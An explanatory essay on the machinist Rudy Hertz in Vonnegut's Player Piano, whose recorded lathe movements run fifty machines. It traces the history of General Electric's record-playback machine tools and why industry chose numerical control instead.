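# Rudy Hertz in Kurt Vonnegut's Player Piano: the machinist whose skill was recorded to run machines

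## What happens to Rudy Hertz in the novel

Rudy Hertz is an old machinist in Kurt Vonnegut's first novel, *Player Piano* (Vonnegut, 1952). He works at a lathe, which spins a metal bar against a cutting tool to shape it. Three young engineers record his movements on tape, then use the tape to run whole rows of lathes with nobody at the controls. General Electric, where Vonnegut had worked in public relations, had built a machine that worked this way in the 1940s. Some roboticists now read the scene as an early case of a person teaching a robot. The recording takes up about two pages, and a sequel set in a saloon follows a dozen pages later.

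The story takes place in Ilium, a fictional city in New York State, ten years after a war that the United States won by "production with almost no manpower". While the workers were away fighting, managers and engineers learned to run the factories without them. Riots followed when the workers came home, and the government jailed thousands under anti-sabotage laws. The engineers and managers now live on the north side of the river, next to the machines. Almost everyone else lives on the south side, in a district called Homestead. A man who cannot do any job better than a machine and has no other income can choose between the Army and the Reconstruction and Reclamation Corps, a government labour force whose members call themselves the "Reeks and Wrecks".

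The title refers to a piano that plays itself from a roll of perforated paper. As the roll turns, each hole makes one key go down. Makers punched many rolls directly from printed music. For others, a pianist played a recording piano that marked a moving sheet of paper whenever a key went down, and a technician cut holes at the marks. Playing one of these recorded rolls moved the keys more or less as the pianist had.

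### The tape in Building 58

Paul Proteus, the hero of the novel, manages the Ilium Works. In the first chapter a warning lamp sends him to Building 58, where lathe group three is producing too many rejects. The group consists of fifty lathes in five ranks of ten. They sweep their tools across steel bars in unison, drop the finished shafts onto belts and start again. Men controlled these lathes by hand until engineers converted them during the war, clumsily in Paul's view. He unlocks a steel box on the floor. Inside, a small loop of magnetic tape runs past the pickups that read it. The loop is a copy of a master tape that recorded Rudy Hertz's movements as he made a shaft for a small electric motor.

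Paul has to try to remember Rudy's name. About thirteen years earlier, he and two colleagues, Ed Finnerty and Lawson Shepherd, had come to a machine shop with new doctorates and orders to record a machinist at work. The foreman pointed out Rudy as his best man. The three joked with the puzzled machinist, connected their apparatus to the controls of his lathe and made the recording. Afterwards they persuaded the foreman to let Rudy off work and took him across the street for a beer.

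The engineers wired their apparatus to the lathe's controls, so the tape recorded when Rudy switched on the power, the speeds he set and the path on which he guided the tool. Paul thinks of this as the "essence" of Rudy, at first only as far as the lathe, the economy and the war effort were concerned. A few lines later that qualification is gone, and Paul can make "the essence of Rudy Hertz" produce one shaft or a thousand by switching in more lathes at a panel.

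Paul remembers a few things about Rudy that the recording apparatus could not pick up. Rudy was small and polite, with big hands and black fingernails. He thought the world could be saved if everyone read a Bible verse each night, and he adored a collie because he had no children. Paul cannot remember what else Rudy said over beer that afternoon, and he supposes that the old man is dead or senile. Paul is the only man in the building who ever knew more about Rudy than his movements, and he has forgotten most of it, though the movements themselves are perfectly preserved in the recording.

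Moore's review essay on the novel, *The Price of Mechanization* (2019), takes the phrase about a distilled essence as evidence that mechanization in Vonnegut's world is "reductive and hierarchical". The tape is clearly reductive. "Hierarchical" fits the manners of the scene at least as well as its technology, because Paul remembers both Rudy's name and the deference that this master of his trade showed to three men just out of university.

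Nobody forced Rudy to take part. He did not quite understand the instruments, but he liked that the engineers had chosen him from thousands of machinists to have his motions "immortalized on tape". This is Paul's memory, and Paul has reasons to remember it kindly, but the saloon scene supports him, because Rudy is still boasting about it there. "Consent" is perhaps too strong a word, since Rudy accepted an honour and, as Paul recalls the scene, nobody explained to him what it was for. The engineers seem high-spirited rather than scheming. They were about twenty-two, and the beer was their idea of "industrial democracy".

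When Paul inspects the tape, it and the pickups are still in good condition, but the lathes have worn out. He estimates that they still waste only a tenth of what they wasted under human control, but he gives them up as "beyond help" and waits for the buzzer that will signal a complete breakdown. Vonnegut does not explain why a good recording of an excellent machinist produces bad shafts. A likely reason is that the loop repeats the cuts of a single afternoon on a machine that has since changed, whereas a machinist could measure one shaft and correct the next cut.

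### The saloon and the player piano

On the same day, Paul crosses the river to buy a bottle of Irish whisky for Finnerty, who is coming to visit. He wears an old leather jacket so that he won't look like an engineer. He goes into a saloon a few doors from the site of an automatic bar he once designed with Finnerty and Shepherd. Their bar had coin machines, conveyor belts and scientifically shaped seats, and it lost almost all its customers within a week. The saloon opened afterward, with bad light, poor ventilation and a human bartender, and did very well.

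Paul stands with his back against an old player piano, and a fat, toothless collie growls at him. The dog's owner is Rudy, an old man who is also toothless and rather deaf. He recognises "young Doctor Proteus" from the plant, but Paul cannot place his face. Rudy then holds out his hands, palms up, and says that there are "not two like them anywhere", as Paul once told him. The collie is the son of the one Rudy talked about over the beer. Paul tells Rudy he was a damn fine machinist, and Rudy replies that his dog and praise from smart men are about all he has.

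The rest of the room has gone quiet. Rudy proposes a toast to old times and does not notice that he drinks it alone. A man with very thick glasses then proposes a toast to "our sons", and this time several men raise their glasses. The man tells Paul that his eighteen-year-old son studied extremely hard for the national classification tests but failed. There were twenty-seven college places for six hundred candidates. The boy is clever with his hands and can take an unfamiliar machine apart and put it back together in ten minutes. The man asks whether there is anything for him at the Works. Paul answers that a job there requires a graduate degree and adds, "That's policy, and I didn't make it." He suggests that the boy could perhaps open a repair shop. The man sighs and says he had meant to open one himself when he lost his job, and so had Joe, Sam and Alf.

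Rudy has missed all of this. He reaches over Paul's shoulder and drops a nickel into the piano, which bangs out "Alexander's Ragtime Band". When Paul tries to leave with his bottle, Rudy grips his arm, because the song is in Paul's honour. He points at the moving keys as if the machine were brand new and shouts that they go up and down just the way the player hit them. When the music stops, he says it makes you feel "kind of creepy", and that you can "almost see a ghost sitting there playing his heart out". Paul twists free and hurries to his car. The next chapter opens with his wife, Anita, telling him he looks as though he has seen a ghost.

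As Rudy understands it, the piano roll works like the tape in Building 58. A man made certain movements once, and now the keys repeat them without him, as the cutting tools repeat Rudy's. Rudy finds this strange in the pianist's case but does not connect it with his own, and Paul, who had Rudy's tape in front of him a few hours earlier, says nothing. Unlike most pianists recorded on rolls, Rudy is still alive, and he is buying the music across the river from the machines that run on his movements.

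The following evening, Paul returns to the saloon with Finnerty and gets drunk. At closing time he wakes in a booth and finds Finnerty, who has just quit a top job in Washington, improvising savagely on the player piano by hand.

The same evening, a young man named Alfy shows another kind of skill. He earns his living by betting strangers that he can name the tune a band is playing on television with the sound off, which he does by watching the musicians move. He can pass on a few tricks, such as watching the bass drum quiver, but he "couldn't tell you" in detail how he does it. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge, meaning skill that a person can exercise but cannot fully put into words. It helps explain why the engineers recorded Rudy turning a shaft and didn't need him to describe how he did it.

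### Who loses by it

Rudy loses rather little. He was about ready to retire when the engineers recorded him, so the tape replaced at most the last stretch of his working life. Thirteen years later he has his beer, his dog and his pride. Vonnegut adds that the pride rests on ignorance, because Rudy is "addled", remembers only his prime and cannot grasp what has happened since he retired. It is hard to point to anything he now lacks because of the tape, though a reader may well think the engineers wronged him by letting him half understand what they were doing.

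The other men in the saloon are in a different position from Rudy. They are in their thirties, forties and fifties, and they remember everything, including the riots some years ago in which they smashed machines. One loop now runs fifty lathes. If each lathe once had its own operator, fifty jobs on each shift are gone for younger machinists. The man with the thick glasses complains on behalf of his son, and a boy with quick hands and poor test results might once have become the next Rudy Hertz.

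When they meet again, the man tells Paul that his son has hanged himself, then sees Paul's horror and admits that he never had a son. He is the Reverend James J. Lasher, a chaplain in the Reconstruction and Reclamation Corps with a master's degree in anthropology, and he wanted to see how one of the "superbrains" worked. The lie weakens the saloon scene as testimony, but less than one might expect, because Lasher insists on his way out that men really do worry about what their sons have to live for, and that "some sons do hang themselves".

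Other characters say much the same, and their stories are true. When Paul's car breaks down, a former millwright, a man who installed and maintained factory machinery, cuts a new fuel pump gasket from the sweatband of his own hat. He takes five dollars for it, says it is the first money he has earned in five years, and asks Paul for a job. Edgar Hagstrohm of Chicago, whom the government's personnel machines pick out as the statistically average American, has a house, a car, full insurance and a wall of appliances. He tells his wife that he is nothing but a Reek and Wreck and "that's all my kids'll be". Even a manager has this worry. Fred Garth, who runs the works in Buffalo, has a son who studied harder than any child in the neighbourhood, failed the same tests and is waiting for a second attempt.

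These boys are shut out partly by a rule. Paul tells the man in the saloon that a graduate degree is required, and the colleges have only a few places. He doesn't say that a machine can do whatever the man's son could do. This is good evidence for Moore's argument that Vonnegut's target is less the technology than the social structure behind it, and that automation serves as cover for a concentration of power. But the technology and the social structure are hard to separate in Rudy's case, because without the tape the Works would still need people at its lathes and could not keep the rule about degrees.

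Anita disagrees with Paul as soon as he tells her about the saloon. She thinks the men proved that they admire him. She asks whether the boy is starving, and Paul admits that nobody starves. She says the boy has a home and warm clothes, just as he would if he were running "a stupid machine", swearing at it and going on strike every year. Paul gives in and wishes it were a hundred years later, with everybody used to the change.

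Her argument is stronger than the way she makes it. Goods are cheaper and more plentiful than before the war, and Paul has been telling his secretary how dull and unreliable factory work used to be. Lasher, who opposes the engineers, concedes that well before the machines took over, at least half the workers did not understand the equipment they ran, and that their part in the economy did little for their self-respect. Rudy was an exception, because he was the best man in his shop and had more to be proud of than someone who fed sheet metal into a press.

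Paul finds his answer only weeks later, when he drives Anita into Homestead to make her look at it. He tells her that people like the two of them have taken from the others "the feeling of being needed and useful". She observes that they all look well fed. Later that night she asks what else "we" could possibly give them, and Paul seizes on the question because it assumes that everything in the world is now theirs to give or withhold. He says that everybody once had some skill or some willingness to work that he could trade for what he wanted. This objection is stronger than the one about self-respect because it concerns who depends on whom, so it holds even if the old jobs were miserable. Anita is badly placed to dismiss it, since she was a secretary at the Works during the war and machines were about to take over her job when Paul married her.

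In a 1973 *Playboy* interview quoted in Miller's Book Review, Vonnegut's view seems to have fallen between the husband's and the wife's. He said that having "a little clicking box" make the decisions was perfectly sensible and not vicious, but that it was too bad for the people "who got their dignity from their jobs".

### From the machinist to the engineer

Rudy's lathe belongs to the second stage of a history that Paul sketches for his secretary, Katharine Finch, on the day he inspects the tape. The First Industrial Revolution devalued muscle work, and the second devalued routine mental work, which Katharine describes as people sitting in one place "using their senses, then a reflex". Paul credits this division to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote about automatic control in the 1940s. When Katharine asks about a third revolution, Paul guesses that it would devalue human thinking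 and that big computers have already started it in specialised fields. He hopes not to be around for the final step.

Calling a master machinist's work routine is a little odd, because making the first good shaft took judgement, which is why the foreman picked Rudy, his best man. Making the next thousand is repetition, and the tape of Rudy's movements lets the engineers do that without him.

That evening Paul reads a speech on the subject to his staff. His superior Kroner measures the first industrial revolution in horsepower, with one horsepower doing the work of about twenty-two men. Paul can find no such unit for the second, because nobody measures how much boredom a machine has spared people. Kroner suggests a graph showing working hours falling as the number of vacuum tubes rises. Finnerty, drunk, proposes adding addiction, alcoholism and suicide, which rose along with the number of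 tubes. Paul objects that he cannot prove a connection.

The literary scholar Morse, in *Sensational Implications*, writes that the third revolution is about to begin when the novel takes place. But Paul's remark suggests that it is already under way, as does EPICAC XIV, the giant computer that decides how many refrigerators the country will make and how many engineers it will need. Morse traces EPICAC to ENIAC, the thirty-ton electronic computer first shown to the public in 1946.

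Bud Calhoun, the young manager of the petroleum terminal and a born inventor, is the first person in Ilium to feel the change. He has built a car that opens its own door and talks, and he can sketch a working mouse alarm in an afternoon. Then he invents a device that runs the terminal. He says, with a mixture of pride and remorse, that it does the job "a whole lot better than Ah did it". His employers abolish the job classification, and seventy-two people, including Bud, lose their jobs. He receives five hundred dollars from the company's suggestion scheme, the biggest award of the year.

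Morse thinks Bud's firing makes clear the novel's view that companies will replace people with more reliable machines wherever they can, without considering the harm to those people. The firing is also harsher than what happens to Rudy. Rudy let the engineers record his movements without seeing what the recording was for, and he was about to stop work anyway. Bud is young, holds the fourth-best-paid job in Ilium and understands the machine completely because he designed it, but this does not protect him. Paul thinks Bud should be designing things for a living, but an aptitude test once found that he had no talent for design, and the personnel machines are set up to follow the test. Bud ends up supervising projects for the Reeks and Wrecks.

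Bud keeps inventing even on the morning he loses his job. He notices how long it takes Katharine, whom he is courting, to clear a visitor at the gate, and he designs on the spot a box with buttons and two lights that could do it for her. She bursts into tears. Bud tries to make peace by telling her that it would not be hard to replace "him" with a gadget either, and Paul, listening from the next office, guesses that Bud is pointing at him.

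## General Electric's recorded machine tools and what Vonnegut saw

In 1947, engineers at General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, demonstrated a machine tool that could do what the lathes in the novel's Building 58 do. Someone guided the tool through a cut while a tape recorded its movements, and the machine then repeated the cut from the tape. The engineers called this record-playback. Noble (2011), in *Forces of Production*, reconstructed the project from patents, trade articles and interviews with the engineers thirty years later. Noble was a historian who wrote the book as a contribution to the labor movement, and he thought industry had thrown away a promising method. His opinions call for some caution, but his description of the machine closely matches General Electric's patent.

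### Earlier attempts to record a machine tool

Lloyd Sponaugle of Akron, Ohio, applied for a patent on the idea in 1944. He started from the duplicator, a machine tool that copies a pattern by following it with a stylus. As a person moved the stylus, Sponaugle's apparatus would mark a tape or film each time the stylus had travelled two thousandths of an inch in any direction. Motors would later repeat those steps. The steps were coarse for machining, so the surface would come out in tiny facets that someone had to smooth by hand. Sponaugle also proposed closing the tape into a loop and running any number of machines from one record, even machines in another city. Apparently nobody built the machine.

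Leif Eric de Neergaard of Manhasset, New York, got rid of the facets in *Method and means for recording and reproducing displacements*, a patent he applied for in 1945. In the simplest version, a toothed bar attached to the stylus cuts fine parallel grooves in a strip of clear plastic moving past at constant speed. The grooves run straight while the stylus is still and shift sideways by the same distance as the stylus when it moves. Dark pigment fills the grooves so that they can be read with a beam of light. General Electric later adopted de Neergaard's term for the method, "record-playback".

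Eric Leaver was working on the same problem in Toronto. He co-wrote "Machines Without Men", an article on automatic factories that *Fortune* published in November 1946, and in 1947 he demonstrated a nine-inch lathe that repeated recorded work. Leaver and Mounce's patent, *Method and apparatus for the automatic control of machinery* (1949), describes a lathe with apparatus that records the tool's position as the operator turns the ordinary feed handle. They filed it on 1 May 1947. (Noble's main text gives 1949, the year the patent came out, but his footnote has the right date.) General Electric did not file until February 1949, so the Canadians have the better documented claim to being first. The General Electric engineers told Noble that they heard of Leaver's lathe only after they had demonstrated their own.

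According to patents, two companies had working record-playback systems by 1947. Histories that credit General Motors with pioneering the method in the 1950s are therefore wrong, though the company may have used it later.

### The strike at Schenectady

Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, two young engineers in General Electric's Industrial Control Division, began their project in 1946. A strike had closed all the company's plants at the start of that year, for the first time in its history. In Schenectady, members of Local 301 of the United Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers had voted seven to one to strike for two dollars more a day. Fifteen thousand of them were at the gates by six in the morning on 15 January.

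Engineers were on the company's side in this dispute, and the strikers refused to let in those assigned to maintain the plant. Weeks later, a party of foremen and engineering trainees crawled through a snowy field to get past the pickets and found the buildings full of rats. In March the company settled for a raise of eighteen and a half cents an hour, roughly three quarters of the demand, assuming an eight-hour day.

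Most of the union's early organizers had been machinists, toolmakers or machine operators. Leo Jandreau, the president of Local 301, had once been a machinist in the industrial control department, where Holmes and Peaslee worked. Lemuel Boulware, the vice president who took charge of labor relations, told a management meeting that the events of the strike "must never happen again". General Electric adopted a take-it-or-leave-it style of bargaining, attacked the union's leaders as communists, and pushed for faster work and new machinery.

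Noble presents record-playback as part of that campaign. The strike helps explain why managers were keen on automation and let Holmes set up his project, but Holmes himself wanted to find new uses for devices developed during the war. He had read the *Fortune* article with great interest, though he complained that it described what was possible "without indications as to how". The company regarded the work as a speculative experiment. Holmes recalled that the workers had little chance to react to it, because "we didn't go tell the union about the project".

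### From a wire recorder to a machine tool

Holmes and Peaslee first tried to control a machine with a light-sensitive device that followed lines on paper, but they could not keep the paper to a reasonable length. Orrin Livingston, a consulting engineer who oversaw the project, suggested recording electrical signals instead.

For their first test they used a motor with a counter on it, a wire recorder and a selsyn, a small electrical device whose output signal shifts in phase as its shaft turns. They recorded the motor making a certain number of revolutions, and when they played the wire back, the motor made the same number again. But a wire could hold only one channel, and a machine tool moves in two or three directions, so Peaslee took a single-track tape recorder made for songs and widened it to four tracks, enough for three directions of movement and a reference signal.

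The engineers originally planned to record a stylus following a template, a cut-out model of the part's outline. They later expanded the plan to include recording a machine while someone ran it by hand. Recording a machinist, as happens to Rudy, was therefore an addition to the original plan, although it is the only method in the novel.

### How the tape moved the tool

Livingston and Peaslee (1951), in *Programming control system*, describe the arrangement on a production lathe. Two long threaded rods, called lead screws, move the tool, one along the workpiece and the other in and out. An electric motor turns each screw, which also turns the shaft of a selsyn.

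Two alternating voltages can rise and fall at the same rate but out of step. The gap between them is their phase difference, measured in degrees, with 360 degrees to a full cycle. The selsyn converts a position into a phase difference. An oscillator feeds it a steady reference voltage of 400 cycles a second, and it outputs a voltage of the same frequency, shifted by the angle of its shaft. If the screw makes a quarter turn and the selsyn's shaft turns with it, the output shifts by 90 degrees.

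To make a recording, the operator clamps a piece of metal in the lathe, brings the tool to a known zero point and starts the tape. One track records the reference voltage, and each selsyn's output has its own track. The operator then cuts the part by moving two electrical sliders that set the direction and speed of the motors, although the patent also allows an automatic device to follow a pattern. Rudy, who is proud of his hands, would have used them to turn the feed handle on Leaver's lathe, but here he would have moved the sliders.

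For playback, the operator rewinds the tape, puts in fresh metal and returns the tool to the same zero point. The reference voltage now comes from the tape and feeds the selsyns, whose outputs show where the screws are. The recorded tracks show where the screws were at the same point in the original cut. A circuit compares the two signals for each screw and produces a voltage that grows with the error and changes sign with its direction. That voltage drives the motor, which turns the screw and, through it, the selsyn, so the error shrinks towards zero. This correction is continuous, so the tool follows the recorded path.

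Noble gives the gearing as one turn of the selsyn for every 0.075 inch of travel. A full turn is 360 degrees, so a thousandth of an inch corresponds to:

360° × 0.001 ÷ 0.075 = 4.8°

General Electric's system was also accurate to a thousandth of an inch, about as good as any template-following machine then on sale. To hold the tool that closely, the circuits had to respond to a shift of less than one seventieth of a cycle, or about 33 millionths of a second at 400 cycles a second.

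Suppose the tool was 0.300 inch from zero at some moment in the recorded cut but has reached only 0.297 inch on playback. At 0.300 inch the selsyn has made exactly four turns. At 0.297 inch it is 14.4 degrees short, so the motor drives the screw forward until the gap closes. However, the signal repeats after every complete turn, so positions of 0.225, 0.300 and 0.375 inch all give the same phase. The operator must therefore start from the right zero point, and the tool must never fall behind by more than half a turn, or 0.0375 inch, because the motor would then pull it towards the wrong turn. Leaver and Mounce dealt with this by adding a second device that turned more slowly and tracked coarse position.

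The reference track also prevented errors if the tape stretched in a warm room, because the reference and position signals stretched together and the phase difference between them stayed the same. The system could also record on-and-off commands for the motor that spun the work, the oil pump and the coolant. This is close to Vonnegut's description of Rudy as the man who turned on the power and controlled the cutting tool.

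### What the tape could not correct

Peaslee counted it as an advantage that the tape would record a machinist's unconscious actions as well as his deliberate ones, including the small adjustments he made as his tool wore down. On playback this could just as easily be a fault, because the tape records an adjustment without the reason for it. If a machinist notices that his cutting edge has worn by two thousandths of an inch and moves the tool in by that much, the tape will repeat the move at the same point in every later part. If the edge is fresh, the cut will be two thousandths too deep, and because the bar is spinning, the shaft's diameter will be four thousandths too small.

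The comparison circuit could not catch the mistake because it only compared a screw's position with its recorded position, and nothing measured the finished part. A loose slide, a blunt edge, a harder piece of steel or a change in temperature could spoil the part while the phase error stayed at zero. The failing lathes in the novel fit this weakness well, since the machines have worn but the tape is still good. Vonnegut may have worked this out himself or heard an engineer mention it.

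According to Noble, most designers of automatic machine tools at the time expected that once they had a tape, an unskilled operator would do little more than load and unload the machine. Leaver and Mounce left slightly more to the operator. In their patent, the operator measures the metal after the first cut and, if its diameter differs from the original's, resets the lathe by hand before continuing. This corrects for differences at the start of a job but not for a tool that goes blunt halfway through.

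The engineers planned to edit the recordings rather than replay them exactly. They expected to erase mistakes and record those stretches again, and to cut out the pauses in which a machinist measured the part or looked at the drawing. They also planned to record slowly, for accuracy, and play back fast, to take advantage of new, faster cutting tools. At the early demonstrations, however, they had trouble stopping and restarting a recording without losing synchronism, and they could not yet play a tape back faster than they had made it.

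If they had succeeded, the finished tape would have been something like an edited piano roll, with a better and faster performance than the machinist gave while being recorded. In the novel, Paul and his colleagues do not edit their recording, as far as the reader knows.

### What Vonnegut remembered

The sources disagree about when Vonnegut worked at General Electric. Noble puts him there in the early 1950s. Standish, who interviewed him for *Playboy* in 1973, says he worked there in public relations from 1947 to 1950 and left because his reaction to the scientists' cheerful plans was turning into a book. The earlier dates are more convincing, because Vonnegut told Standish that he saw the machine that inspired the novel in 1949. Those dates also put him in Schenectady for almost all of the record-playback project, since the company moved Holmes to other work in about 1950.

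The machine Vonnegut described to Standish was a milling machine, not a lathe. It used a rotating cutter to shape rotor blades for gas turbines, a job that was expensive to have a machinist do. Vonnegut called the machine "computer-operated" and said the men working on it foresaw all sorts of machines run by "little boxes and punched cards".

Vonnegut gave Noble a similar account in a 1977 letter. The first fully automated machine tool he saw was a milling machine for turbine blades, "a secret then", which the company had built because ordinary machinists found the blades so hard to cut. The people who showed it to him were sheepish. They wanted no publicity, because the union would put "the ugliest possible interpretation" on it and make its members afraid of losing their jobs. Vonnegut's job was to release only stories that made people think well of the company, and he understood the problem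 without being told.

Vonnegut also told Noble that some of the older men on the project were sentimental about the company's skilled workers and spoke frankly about the unhappiness that automation would cause. "Their unease, in fact, inspired me to write Player Piano," he wrote. Nobody refused to take part, and everybody believed that technical advances were good by definition and would end dehumanizing work. In the novel, the engineers who record Rudy are young and don't feel this unease. Paul feels it only years later, when he is running the factory.

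The two accounts agree on the milling machine and the turbine blades, and neither, as far as Noble quotes the letter, mentions a tape or a recorded machinist. Punched cards suggest a machine that worked from calculated figures rather than by copying someone's movements. Vonnegut could have seen such a machine. Noble mentions a milling machine at the University of Texas that ran from cards at about this time. A machine that nobody was supposed to write about is also hard to reconcile with record-playback, which General Electric demonstrated to equipment manufacturers, Air Force representatives and the trade press.

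Noble nevertheless states flatly that the record-playback project inspired the novel. The best evidence is the novel itself, which features a lathe, magnetic tape and a recorded machinist. A card-controlled milling machine is unlikely to have suggested all of these, and Holmes and Peaslee were demonstrating a lathe at the same works while Vonnegut was writing publicity there. He probably saw their lathe, or heard about it from people who had, and combined it with the milling machine he later remembered. This is an inference from the book and the dates. Neither Holmes nor Peaslee is on record as saying that Vonnegut attended a demonstration.

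Vonnegut may also have drawn on a labor dispute at General Electric. In February 1949, the month it applied for its patent, the company was studying how fast its machinists could turn shafts. A week later, lathe operators in Building 16 walked out over the speed of the work. As a company publicist, Vonnegut probably heard about the walkout, and Rudy is recorded turning a shaft on a lathe, but nothing shows that Vonnegut had the dispute in mind.

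No real machinist has been identified as the model for Rudy Hertz, and there may never have been one. General Electric employed some of the most skilled machinists in the world, but the engineers did all the machining for its recordings themselves, in a laboratory. Rudy resembles the machinist in the engineers' sales talk more than anyone known to have made the recordings. Holmes's superior, Harry Palmer, described the system as a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists", and Vonnegut remembered the argument that no time would be wasted on training a new generation of them. In the novel, the foreman points out Rudy as his best man, and the company records his work to run many machines.

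People at General Electric read *Player Piano* eagerly when it came out, if only to look for themselves and their friends in it, but most dismissed its message as fictional excess. Holmes called the story "nonsense" and a series of "fanciful exaggerations", and concluded that Vonnegut "imbibed too much". Noble reports no complaint from Holmes about the tape or the lathes, so Holmes apparently objected to the story itself.

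## Why industry chose programmed machines over recorded machinists

Most automatic machine tools follow a program rather than replay a machinist's movements. In this method, called numerical control, a programmer works out the tool's movements from the drawing of the part, so nobody has to make the part first. Noble argues that managers preferred numerical control largely because it took control of the work away from machinists. If he is right, the engineers in *Player Piano* use a kind of automation that real managers rejected largely because it left men like Rudy too much power.

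### Two ways to make a tape

John Parsons, whose company made helicopter rotor blades, used punched-card machines to calculate points along the curve of a blade. He then proposed using the results to control the cutting machine directly. In 1949 the US Air Force gave him a 21-month, $200,000 contract, according to *Continuous Path* (Hamilton, 1997), a thesis on automatic control in British industry. The work soon moved to MIT's Servomechanisms Laboratory, which pushed Parsons out in 1951 and demonstrated a numerically controlled milling machine in September 1952. In *Numerical Control* (1991), Reintjes, an engineer who took part in the work, gives MIT's account.

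Suppose a shop needs a shaft that widens from 1 inch to 1.5 inches in diameter over a length of 2 inches. With record-playback, a machinist reads the drawing, clamps a bar in the lathe and cuts the shaft, measuring as he goes. A tape records the tool's movements as he works and is complete once he has cut the shaft correctly.

With numerical control, a programmer works from the same drawing at a desk. The tool has to travel 2 inches along the bar while moving 0.25 inch away from the bar's center, which adds half an inch to the diameter. The programmer writes down the end points of that line, the cutting speed, the number of passes and anything else the machine must do. Someone then punches these instructions into a tape, which isn't tested until the machine cuts the first shaft from it. The control circuits calculate the positions between the end points. If each electrical pulse moves the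 tool a thousandth of an inch, the circuits send 2,000 pulses to the motor that moves it along the bar and 250 to the motor that moves it outward, or one outward step for every eight along. A curve takes much more arithmetic, and engineers soon turned to computers for it.

Noble compares numerical control to the loom that Joseph-Marie Jacquard built in 1804. Someone drew the cloth's pattern on graph paper, worked out which threads to lift at each pass of the shuttle, and punched a card for each pass, with holes that let pins through so that those threads rose. The cards could be made without weaving the cloth first. In this comparison, record-playback is like a recorded piano roll, which a pianist had to make by playing the piece. The Numerical Control Society seems to have liked the comparison to the loom, since it gave out annual Jacquard awards.

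The loom and the player piano are useful to compare because both run from stored patterns, but the patterns come from different sources. The comparison is slightly inexact because some piano rolls were punched from printed music, which is the loom's method. Rudy is right about the ghost in the saloon piano only if a pianist recorded that roll.

### Why General Electric gave up

General Electric got no orders from its early demonstrations of the recording lathe. Some of the visitors' technical objections were fair. When the engineers recorded a tracer following a template, the motor that followed the template introduced small errors, and the motor that followed the tape on playback added more. The demonstration lathe also moved its tool in only two directions, while the Air Force was starting to want aircraft parts that needed five axes, with the cutter moving in three directions and tilting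 in two more. A recording of a machinist could contain only motions that a machinist could make.

Other objections to recording machinists were weaker. Visitors thought the recording system's roughly two hundred vacuum tubes were too many for a shop floor, but the MIT machine was hardly simpler. Harry Ankeney of Giddings and Lewis, a machine tool builder, recalled that anyone who saw the MIT machine's racks of equipment would have refused to put it in a machine shop. Another objection was that recordings were limited by human skill, but Noble estimates that more than 90 percent of metalworking jobs fell within those limits.

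General Electric also sold the system badly. It dealt only with companies that built machine tools, and they had little interest in making their own designs obsolete. Harry Palmer, who supervised the project, thought the shops that used the tools would have wanted the system, but "they never knew about it".

John Diebold, who studied industrial automation at Harvard Business School, saw those shops as the natural customers. He called record-playback "a very good solution" for short production runs because it could bring automatic machining to the job shop, a workshop that makes small batches to order. But he wrote that copying hand motions was not "the most fruitful use of control technology". He wanted new kinds of machines that would also handle materials and inspect the product. Record-playback suited the shops of 1950, but Diebold was more interested in the factories that might replace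 them.

Palmer told Noble that General Electric made no effort to push record-playback after 1949, when it accepted a multimillion-dollar order for numerical control equipment. That date looks too early for such an order because it is three years before the MIT demonstration, but the company had clearly lost interest by the early 1950s. It sold one full system, to Giddings and Lewis, for a mill that would cut aircraft skins at Lockheed under an Air Force contract. The system would record a tracer following a template, so even this machine would not have recorded a machinist. Giddings and Lewis then switched to tapes that a computer prepared from figures, and demonstrated the result in June 1955. General Electric went on selling controls under the name "record-playback". The manual at first included a section on how to make a tape at the machine, but the company soon deleted it.

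An engineer from a leading machine tool company summed up the main objection in a joke: "Do what I say, not what I do." Noble finds two complaints in it. One is that the machine could only repeat what a person could already do, and the other is that it should do what managers say, not what workers do. The wording fits the first reading better, because the same "I" both speaks and acts.

People at General Electric made the second complaint openly, so it does not depend on the joke. Earl Troup, who worked on industrial applications, said record-playback left the machinist in control of speeds, number of cuts and output, while numerical control gave that control to management. He added, "and why shouldn't we have control over it?" John Dutcher, a consulting engineer there, had designed an automatic grinder for Bethlehem Steel, which complained that its operators would finish only eight rolls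 a day "no matter what". He said record-playback could not have solved that problem. Orrin Livingston, one of the recording system's inventors, said managers liked numerical control because they could sit in their offices, write down what they wanted and not have to "argue".

### Thomas Edwards and the Air Force

Thomas Edwards had a better chance than anyone at General Electric to change the outcome. He was an engineer in his fifties with long experience in metalworking, and in 1951 the Air Force assigned him to monitor the MIT project. At project meetings, he argued that digital commands suited jobs that needed a hundred or fewer a minute, whereas the MIT milling machine needed 15,000 a minute. He said it would be cheaper to record the movements of a template follower or "a human hand on a handwheel", because this needed no high-speed computer and produced the tape along with the first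 part. To avoid tying up a production machine, he proposed making the recordings on an "indicer", a small office version of a milling machine. In a recommendation to his superior, he proposed to spend his "entire energies" on this cheaper form of control.

William Pease, who directed the MIT project, complained that he could not get a clear statement of what Edwards wanted, and he was writing directly to a lieutenant colonel who favored numerical control. Captain Joseph Columbro, to whom Edwards reported, told Noble that Edwards "had me convinced". But the Air Force had already put money into the MIT machine, and in 1950 it had taken over Whirlwind, MIT's large digital computer. The Air Force turned down the recording projects Edwards later put together with outside engineers, and he left in frustration. In 1981 Columbro was managing a job shop and complaining that his numerically controlled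 machines were unreliable.

Edwards based his argument on cost and simplicity, and he does not seem to have discussed who should control the shop floor. His defeat therefore shows the influence of Air Force money and MIT's commitment to computers, but it offers little evidence about managers' distrust of machinists.

### Who would make the next tape

In 1984, Noble argued that engineers and military officers, as well as managers, had reasons to prefer programmed machines. Engineers liked formal methods and wanted to remove human error, and officers were used to central command. He thought managers wanted control partly for its own sake, even where it cost them money. If a factory had depended on recordings, its machinists and their union would have had a strong claim to the work of making them.

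Noble criticizes *Player Piano* on the same grounds. He writes that Vonnegut understood that the tape depended on a machinist's skill but "did not explore the full implications of that fact". Every new or changed part needs a new tape, so a factory that ran on recordings would have had to keep calling its machinists back to the lathe. In the novel, the engineers never need Rudy again.

The novel's account is defensible, because how much work recording leaves for machinists depends on how often the parts change. Noble is thinking of a shop that makes batches of twenty, where a machinist still cuts one part in every twenty. Vonnegut is thinking of a shop that makes the same shaft by the hundred thousand and needs a machinist only for the first. The lathes in Building 58 are still making copies of the one shaft that Rudy cut about thirteen years earlier.

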